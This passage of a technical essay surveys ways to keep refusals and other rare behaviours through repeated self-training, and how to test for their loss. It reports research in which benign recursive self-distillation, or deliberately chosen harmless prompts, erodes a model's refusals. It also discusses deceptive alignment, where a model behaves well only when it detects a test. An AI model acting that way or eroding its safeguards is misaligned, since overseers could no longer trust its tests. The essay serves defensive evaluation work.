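where f₀(x) is a feature's activation in the original model on prompt x, f(x) is its current activation, and the sum covers every feature in the circuit. Training maximises the usual objective minus λ · L_anchor. KL divergence compares distributions, but an activation is a single number, so one of the paper's derivations treats each activation as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed variance σ². The divergence then becomes

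(f − f₀)² / (2σ²).

If a feature's activation falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and σ is 1, its contribution is 0.18. Swapping the two models would give the same value, so the direction of the KL divergence does not matter here, although it was very important for the penalties on output probabilities.

All three models refused more than 95% of harmful requests throughout 500 steps of anchored training, and their reasoning scores rose about as much as they did without anchoring. Two harder tests gave similar results. The table shows percentages at the end of training.

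| Run | Refusal without anchoring | Refusal with anchoring | Capability without anchoring | Capability with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85 | 98.47 | 64.72 | 64.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24 | 95.81 | 45.82 | 45.37 |

The 5,000-step run is the best evidence so far that a protection can last through long self-training. The unanchored 9-billion-parameter model's refusal rate is less certain because it matches Qwen3-4B's final rate to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

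Capability fell only slightly, but the increase in wrongful refusals may not have been small. In a test of different values of λ on the Llama model, refusal of harmful requests reached about 90% at λ = 0.5. Larger values made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.8, which kept wrongful refusals "below 18%" on a set of 1,000 everyday instructions. A rate near that limit would mean refusing almost one ordinary request in five, which few users would tolerate. The paper also gives λ as 0.1 when it describes the main experiment. The 0.8 setting fits the reported refusal rates better, but the discrepancy makes it hard to know which side effects go with which results.

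Liu and colleagues compared anchoring with a safety reward from Beaver-Cost, a model that scores how harmful a response is. The safety reward slowed the loss of refusal but did not prevent it, and it reduced the gains in reasoning. They conclude that anchoring is better on both counts and needs less computation. But they do not mention adding harmful requests to the training prompts. If the prompts were only mathematics and coding tasks, nearly all the responses would have been safe. Any small differences in their safety scores would have been noise that interfered with learning the task, and the model could have learned little about refusing from the reward. A fair comparison would include harmful requests in the prompts used to train with the safety reward.

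They also prove that if the anchoring loss stays below ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C·√ε, for some constant C. The proof assumes that refusal depends mainly on the circuit, but the Llama model still refused almost half of the requests with its circuit switched off. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give another reason to test whether the model refuses rather than rely on internal measurements alone. They tracked the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, matching the original logits preserved this direction better than replay did, but the model complied with fewer harmful requests after replay. Llama models trained with replay mostly kept refusing even after the researchers removed the direction.

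### When a model trains on its own refusals

Developers who use replay must decide whether to store the answers along with the prompts. They could store only the harmful requests and let each new model write its own refusals. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) shows that this kind of training can destroy refusal even when every answer is safe at the start.

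In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the prompt and an additional cue, while the student gets only the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher. Training minimises KL(teacher‖student) if the teacher generates the training answers, and KL(student‖teacher) if the student does.

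Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely. They used the same cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", for every request. They measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe questions. With the cue "Excellent" and answers written by the teacher, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. This took 80 to 120 updates, each on a single answer. When the student wrote the answers, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. Scores for mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

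These figures are close to the worst case because, for each setting, the researchers chose the point in training at which harmful behaviour on a validation set was highest, excluding models that produced too much gibberish. But the effect also appeared under more natural conditions. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 55% when another model played a friendly user who praised the student's answers, which were refusals at first. It rose to as much as 64% when the teacher wrote the answers and the user only stated a general preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations.

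The researchers also replaced some of the 20 harmful requests with randomly chosen harmless prompts, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year. The table shows percentage compliance on SORRY-Bench with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
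| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88.3 | 48.6 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 83.6 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 71.7 | 14.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

Compliance rose in eleven of the twelve mixed runs. The exception was Qwen3 trained on its own answers with only five harmful requests. Training settings differed between the runs and each used a single random seed, so the exception may not be due to the mixture. For Phi-4, some mixtures raised compliance more than harmful requests alone did. Adding random harmless prompts therefore does not reliably protect refusals.

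Harmless prompts alone can cause the effect if someone selects them for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated how far an update on each harmless prompt would shift the model towards complying with harmful requests, then trained it on the prompts with the largest estimates. When the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. The prompts were deliberately selected using an already misaligned model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen by accident.

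### Why recursion matters

Compliance did not rise under four other conditions:

- The researchers trained the model in the ordinary way on the 20 safe answers that the teacher had written at the start. This slightly lowered compliance.
- The teacher stayed frozen while the student learned from it.
- The cue was "Do not help with my request".
- All the training prompts were harmless and chosen at random.

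The first two controls show that the damage depended on updating the teacher, and that the safe answers were not harmful in themselves. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model starts 1% of its answers compliantly, and the cue doubles the odds of such a start. A student that matches the teacher exactly will then start 2% of its answers compliantly. If each student becomes the next teacher, the odds double every round, and the share reaches 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten. With a frozen teacher, it stays at 2% however long the training lasts.

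Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this, in which the cue slightly changes the token probabilities and recursion amplifies the change. In support, they found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. They also found larger effects in larger models, which respond more strongly to cues. Compliance rose by 64 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but fell slightly for the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model.

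They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. Before any training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a prompt either left compliance unchanged or lowered it. The hypothesis explains how a small shift can grow, but not why this one ended up favouring compliance.

The experiments also don't show that every loop in which a model writes its own refusals will fail. Without a cue, the teacher and student would be identical, and the distillation loss would be zero. The training also had no filter. A verifier that rejected compliant answers to harmful requests would have removed them as soon as they appeared, though it might not have detected the earlier shift in probabilities. The practical lesson for replay is to store the original refusals along with the requests, and to measure any distance penalty from a frozen model.

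### Teaching the behaviour again from a written rule

Developers can also keep a written description of the required behaviour and teach it again in each generation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers do this for refusals:

1. They give a model a written safety policy along with a request, and the model writes several answers with its reasoning.
2. Another model acts as judge and discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
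3. A separate model rewrites the reasoning so that it discusses safety principles in general and does not recite the policy.
4. The new model trains on the requests, the rewritten reasoning and the answers, without seeing the policy.

In each of several rounds, the developers trained a model, searched for prompts that led it to give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the dataset for this stage of training. Some contained a conversation that had already gone wrong, so that the model would learn to recover and refuse further harmful requests.

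A written policy can bring back a behaviour that the model has almost stopped showing. Suppose a model refuses a disguised request in only 20% of its samples, but in 90% when the policy is in its prompt. With four samples, the chance of getting at least one refusal to train on is 59% without the policy and 99.99% with it. If the model never refused without the policy, drawing more samples that way would not help, but sampling with the policy could still produce refusals to train on.

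The method resembles self-distillation because the teacher sees a text that the student does not. The result for "Do not help with my request" suggests that a cue asking for the required behaviour is safer than an irrelevant one, but a policy that also tells the model to help with harmless requests is more complicated. The model's interpretation of the policy may also change over the generations, even if the wording stays the same. If a weakened model writes the examples and its equally weakened successor judges them, both may overlook the same failures. A frozen judge would at least keep the standard constant.

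Safety training may also come too late if it starts only after self-training. Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training after self-training. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. A longer round might have done better, but the result favours including refusals throughout self-training.

Beam's rounds were used to build one good dataset, so they do not show how long the refusals would survive if later models trained on their own output. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on self-improving systems, lists as an open question whether protections established at one point survive longer sequences of different updates. The replay experiment, with three tasks, and the anchored training, with 5,000 steps, come closest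 to an answer, but neither tested replay or a written policy over many generations of self-training.

### Known behaviours that are rare responses

All of these experiments concern refusal, which should happen almost every time it is called for. But if a dissenting diagnosis belongs in 5% of answers, replaying only dissenting answers would make dissent too common. The developer has to store the original mixture, such as 95 usual diagnoses and five dissenting ones.

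Suppose these stored answers make up 10% of the training data on the medical question in every generation, and the current model's unfiltered answers make up the rest. If dissent has fallen to 1%, the gap between it and the 5% rate in the stored answers shrinks by a tenth each generation, so dissent recovers to 3.6% after ten generations. If a majority vote instead removes all dissent from the model's own answers, replay can keep dissent at only 0.5%.

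Matching the original model's probabilities on the medical question would preserve the 5% share without anyone having to count the dissenting answers. Circuit anchoring looks less suitable. Many refusals use similar wording and may share internal features, but dissenting diagnoses differ from case to case. Nobody has shown that a common circuit produces them.

A written rule could avoid the problem by requiring the model to name both diagnoses and their estimated probabilities whenever the evidence is divided. Every good answer would then include the dissenting diagnosis, so whether a user sees it would no longer depend on which sample they receive. Developers could replay, reward and check these answers as they do refusals. This works only if the model's estimates are sound and the developers can say in advance when the rule applies.

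## Protected tests for rare but required behaviours

Any of these protections can fail unnoticed, so developers have to measure the required behaviours directly. They can't rely on an average score, which can rise while particular answers disappear, as happened in the voting experiments.

Perplexity is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a model gives rare sentences the right probability. This is hard to check with real text because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by treating one model's output as the language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences, had it write a million sentences and trained new models on those, which amounts to one generation of self-training. They could compute the first model's probability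 for any sentence, so they could check the new models exactly. The new models gave too little probability to the first model's sentences, especially the rarest, and too much to garbled sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

The shortfall disappeared on the training sentences, both rare and common, after about five passes through the data, but it remained on new sentences. A developer who tests a behaviour on prompts from the training data may therefore get a perfect score even if the behaviour fails on other prompts.

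### How a protected test set works

A protected test set consists of prompts that developers reserve for measuring one required behaviour at every generation and never use for training. Setting one up takes five steps:

1. Name the behaviour precisely enough that two people would score the same reply in the same way. "Is careful with dangerous requests" is too vague, whereas "gives no usable instructions for making a nerve agent" is something a chemist can check.
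2. Write prompts that call for the behaviour, along with similar prompts that don't, to catch a model that refuses everything.
3. Keep these prompts and close paraphrases of them out of all training data, including any examples used to repair the model after a failed test.
4. Run the test at every generation with the same sampling settings and the same frozen grader.
5. Fix in advance the drop that stops the process. Once a new model has cost weeks of training and beaten its predecessor on every benchmark, it is tempting to decide that 95% is close enough to 98%.

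*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does much of this for text classifiers. It stores the final test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and reuses the set for every version of the model. It reports a regression when a score drops by more than a preset amount. In a pilot with nine datasets, the researchers retrained a classifier, distilled it and then quantised it (stored its weights at lower precision). In 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one came from quantisation. The pilot covered ordinary product updates, not rounds of self-training, but it shows that a fixed test can detect losses that standard benchmark scores do not reveal.

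### Many prompts or many samples

A test of a rare but required behaviour should use many different prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of dangerous requests and never on the rest. A developer who takes 100 samples on each of 30 requests has a 55% chance of including none of that 2%, in which case all 3,000 samples would pass. Taking one sample on each of 3,000 requests would reveal about 60 failures.

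The dissenting diagnosis, by contrast, is better tested with many samples on each of a few cases. With one sample on each of 3,000 medical cases, a 5% rate of dissent produces about 150 dissents, but the developer can't tell whether dissent has vanished from half of the cases and doubled in the others. With 100 samples on each of 30 cases, a 5% rate of dissent would almost always show up in a given case, so its absence is evidence that the rate has fallen there.

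A refusal test may need both, because requests that call for refusal are rare and a model may fail on any given one only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safeguards. For each request, they took one greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and then 10,000 random samples. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

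| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many samples even a very accurate judge will wrongly flag some safe ones. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But a developer who relies on counts this small should have people read the flagged answers.

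Greedy answers are a bad choice for a protected test if users will receive random samples, because self-training could raise the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 20% without changing the most probable answer.

### How many trials a test needs

If a model passes all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. This limit assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty requests in ten phrasings each may behave more like 30 trials than 300, and passing all 30 only rules out failure rates above 9.5% with the same confidence.

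Detecting a decline takes more trials. To compare two models whose true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The constant 7.85 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a fall from 98% to 95%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per model.

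| What the developer wants to know | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Whether failures are below 1% (if none occur) | 299 prompts |
| Whether failures are below 0.1% (if none occur) | 2,995 prompts |
| Whether refusals fell from 98% to 95% | 585 prompts per model |
| Whether refusals fell from 98% to 97.5% | 13,800 prompts per model |
| Whether dissent on one case fell from 5% to 1% | 280 samples per model |
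| Whether dissent on one case fell from 5% to 2.5% | 900 samples per model |

The fourth row shows why developers should compare each model with a fixed standard as well as its predecessor. A loss of half a percentage point per generation is very hard to notice between consecutive models, but after ten generations the refusal rate falls from 98% to 93%.

### Using the same prompts for both models

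The figure of 585 assumes that the two models' results are unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, they will tend to fail on the same ones, and a paired test can use this overlap. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the prompts on which the two models score differently. If the new model is no worse, each difference is equally likely to favour either model.

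Suppose the old model refuses 294 of 300 dangerous requests and the new one refuses 288. If the results are treated as separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7.5% of the time, which is usually too often to count as evidence of a decline. But suppose the developer compares the results prompt by prompt and finds that seven changed from refusal to compliance and one changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that at least seven of the eight would be towards compliance is 9/256, or 3.5%.

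Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. In the formula above, the share of prompts on which the models differ replaces the expression in square brackets. To detect a fall from 98% to 95%, 435 prompts are enough if the models differ on 5% of them, and about 260 are enough if every change is a new failure. In a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.79 percentage points that comparing separate averages would have missed.

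They also recommend removing examples that are unlikely to change, since these cost money and add nothing to the comparison. This is sound advice for a single update, but in a long self-training process, the tenth generation may comply with a request that every early model refused easily. Dropping the easy prompts also makes it impossible to estimate the overall failure rate from the rest.

### Testing at every generation

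Suppose a developer tests each generation on 300 new prompts and stops if 11 or more fail. A model that still refuses 98% of the time has a 4% chance of triggering this rule, and a model that has dropped to 95% has an 89% chance. This is a good test for one generation, but over twenty generations, a model that stays at 98% has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the limit to 15 failures cuts that chance to about 2%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a 95% model in any one generation to 54%.

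To use an ordinary p-value, the developer also has to know in advance how many tests there will be. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the p-value assumes a fixed sample size, so checking the results repeatedly as they come in invalidates it. An e-process, a running measure of evidence, remains valid under repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes such a measure as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

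The hypothesis here is that the model refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests. The bettor starts with $1. Each failure multiplies the money by 2.5 (5% divided by 2%), and each refusal multiplies it by 0.969 (95% divided by 98%). If the model refuses exactly 98% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the bettor expects to gain nothing. The developer stops the process if the money ever reaches $20. A model that meets the standard has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering a stop, however many generations the testing continues. If the model refuses only 95% of the time, the money reaches $20 after about 200 prompts on average.

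*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to let an auditor choose each new test based on earlier results and stop at any point, while still controlling the false-alarm rate.

The guarantee requires new evidence at each step, and reusing prompts can break it. Suppose every generation is tested on the same 100 dangerous requests, and the model always fails to refuse four of them. Even if the model refuses 98% of all dangerous requests, there is a 14% chance that a set of 100 will include at least four it fails to refuse. The money then nearly doubles every generation and passes $20 in the fifth, although the model hasn't changed. Using a new batch for each generation avoids this but requires 2,000 prompts over twenty generations. The developer can still make paired comparisons by running the frozen original model on each new batch.

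### Region and core

All these calculations assume that the grader counts the right thing. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as bags stayed above a fifth, while typical bags fell to 57% of their reference share. The researchers call all the pictures labelled as bags the "region", and call the "core" those in the region that the classifier scores as at least as bag-like as the median real bag.

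In this setting, each training set of 128 pictures had 72 fresh real ones and 56 distorted outputs of the previous model. On average, the distortion raised the region's share of the generated pictures by 2.3 percentage points per round, as pictures of T-shirts moved into the region, and lowered the core's share from 6.5% to 2.8%. A training set then contained about 8.7 typical bags, compared with 12.7 in an all-real set. Without the distortion, the core still shrank, but only to 82% of its reference share.

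Developers can apply the same distinction to refusals. The region would be every reply that a classifier labels a refusal, and the core could be the refusals that a grader scores at least as high as the original model's median refusal. Half of the original model's refusals are then in the core. If the region stays at 98% while the core falls from 50% to 40% of refusals, the replies are getting vaguer or less complete. About 385 refusals per model are enough to detect this change. The grader has to stay frozen for this comparison, and someone has to check that it gives its highest scores to good refusals and not just to familiar wording.

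### Forecasting the loss before it happens

A test finds a loss only after it has happened. Zhang and colleagues tried to forecast the probability that the core would fall below half of its reference share within six rounds, without running all six for every possible setting. Their method separates chance in the training data from the way a network responds to it:

1. They calculated the exact probability of every possible number of bags in the next training set, given the current model's output and the number of fresh real pictures.
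2. They trained many models for a single generation on sets with different numbers of bags and recorded how many bags each model then produced. The material for these sets came from a few short pilot runs.
3. They chained the two sets of probabilities together over six rounds.
4. They fixed the forecasts before running the full sequences that would test them.

For the setting with 72 real pictures, the researchers forecast that 34.6% of runs would lose at least half of the core, and 35.4% did. Across four settings, their forecasts had an average error of 3.14 percentage points, compared with 10.78 points when they assumed that each model simply copies the proportions in its training set. But the better forecasts would not have changed any of the four decisions, because the researchers had set 20% as the highest acceptable risk and both methods put every setting on the correct side of that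 limit.

They also tested the method on ten kinds of generator that produced two-dimensional points. The average error was between 2.60 and 5.69 points for nine of them and 16.38 for the tenth, a standard version of a sampler called DDIM. Its output kept drifting over the rounds, and by the sixth, 47% of its points on the rare side were outliers. Single-generation runs can't show drift that builds up over time. Cutting the sampling procedure short stopped most of the drift and reduced the error to 4.91 points.

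Forecasts based on one kind of processing were also unreliable for another. Forecasts from runs without distortion put the risk at 8.8% for the setting where it was actually 35.4%. A developer who changes the selection rule or the sampling temperature would therefore probably need new calibration runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested only images and two-dimensional points, not language models, and the image experiments used one pair of classes. A language model learns thousands of behaviours in shared weights, and interference from other training can build up over generations, much as the DDIM drift did. That drift was the method's one clear failure, and it may be the most relevant result for language models.

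### Estimating very low probabilities

Even 10,000 samples are too few to measure a failure that occurs once in a million answers. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make such a distribution by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample an answer x from the steered model and give it the weight

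w(x) = P_original(x) / P_steered(x).

The average weight across all samples, counting each harmless answer as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the steered one. Its weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the steered model will be this answer, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer.

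On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 steered samples per request gave results close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, so it might help measure a dissenting diagnosis that had become very rare. It requires access to the model's weights and a steered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If steering doesn't make one of the original's kinds of failure more likely, the estimate will usually be too low.

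Small changes in wording can also shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore forecasts how many queries in real use will have a high probability of failure, even if none in the test did. The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the extremes. The log-normal distribution, a common assumption, moderately underestimated the extremes and so severely underestimated how often bad queries would occur.

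These methods deal with rare responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a different problem, failures that occur only on rare inputs, using models of one, two and four layers. The models always gave their most probable next token, and the inputs were random strings of tokens. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true values.

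Importance sampling, which here searches for inputs that produce the token, gave the best results. Another method did better than ordinary sampling and does not need to find any such input. It splits the model's internal activity on each sample into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

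In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the searches often turned up nothing for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, while recombining the parts gave estimates that were too high. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, so that a probability of one in a million becomes, for example, six steps of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased but varied more in accuracy from token to token. When underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, recombining the parts did better because it tends to err on the high side. A developer checking for nerve-agent instructions might well prefer a method that errs in that direction.

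None of this is ready for testing real refusals. A refusal is many tokens long, real prompts are not random strings, and nobody has shown that these estimates remain accurate in models with more than four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee. For now, a developer can measure failure rates down to perhaps one in 10,000 on known prompts, but cannot measure the chance that an unknown prompt will cause a failure.

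### Leaked prompts and selection on the test

A protected set loses its value if its prompts get into the training data. In self-training this can happen indirectly, such as when developers show the model some test prompts as examples and it writes close variations. Hashing the test file detects changes to it but not copying. Developers can check for leaks by occasionally writing new prompts to the same specification and comparing results. If a model refuses 98% of the old prompts and 90% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked, or the new ones are harder. Running the original model on both sets helps to separate these explanations, because it never trained on anything produced during the loop.

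Using the test to select models can do similar damage, even without a leak. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates for the next generation, each with a true refusal rate of 95%, tests them on 300 prompts, and rejects any that fail 11 or more. Each candidate has an 11% chance of passing by luck, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass. The best of them will typically score close to 97%. Repairing a failed model and retesting it until it passes has the same effect. Developers should therefore choose among candidates with a separate development set and use the protected set once, on the model they have chosen. If that model fails, the next attempt needs new prompts and a stricter limit on failures.

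### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave well only when it appears to be under test. Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Testing with more prompts of the same kind would not reveal this, since the model would pass them all. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in use, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident. This is a research proposal, and existing estimation methods are far from adequate for it.

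A more modest precaution is to make test prompts resemble real ones. A request for weapons buried in a long conversation about farm chemicals looks much less like a test than a list of 300 blunt requests does. Developers can also use real dangerous requests as test prompts after removing identifying details, if privacy rules allow it. Neither precaution would work against a model that was good at telling test prompts from real ones, so a perfect score is strong evidence only about the model's behaviour on prompts like those in the test.

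### Who decides which behaviours to protect

A protected set covers only the behaviours that somebody has named, since the data cannot show which ones are required. Developers will tend to choose behaviours that are easy to score, which favours refusals over warranted dissent. They also have an interest in passing their own tests. It would therefore make sense for the people affected when a behaviour is lost to help write the list. For a medical model, they would include doctors who hold minority views on diagnosis and patients whose conditions doctors often miss.

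These people will disagree, sometimes about the behaviour itself. If one group of doctors considers a dissenting diagnosis sound and another considers it dangerous, a developer who requires it in 5% of answers is siding with the first group. The developer can at least record who made the choice, on what evidence and when it is due for review. Reviews are necessary because a requirement can become wrong. If new research confirms the dissenting diagnosis, a model that gives it in most answers should not fail the test for exceeding 5%.

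The list can't be very long either. Fifty behaviours with 300 prompts each would require 15,000 prompts per generation, many of them written by experts. More tests also raise the risk of a false alarm. To keep that risk at 5% overall, each of fifty separate e-processes would have to reach $1,000 instead of $20, so each loss would take longer to detect.

To find behaviours that nobody has listed, a developer can keep the original model and compare its answers with those of each successor on a broad sample of ordinary prompts. People can then read the answers that differ and add any behaviour worth keeping to the list. With enough answers per prompt, this can reveal rare responses that a successor no longer gives. It is much less useful for behaviours that only rare requests call for, because a request that makes up one prompt in 10,000 is unlikely to be in a sample small enough for people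 to read.
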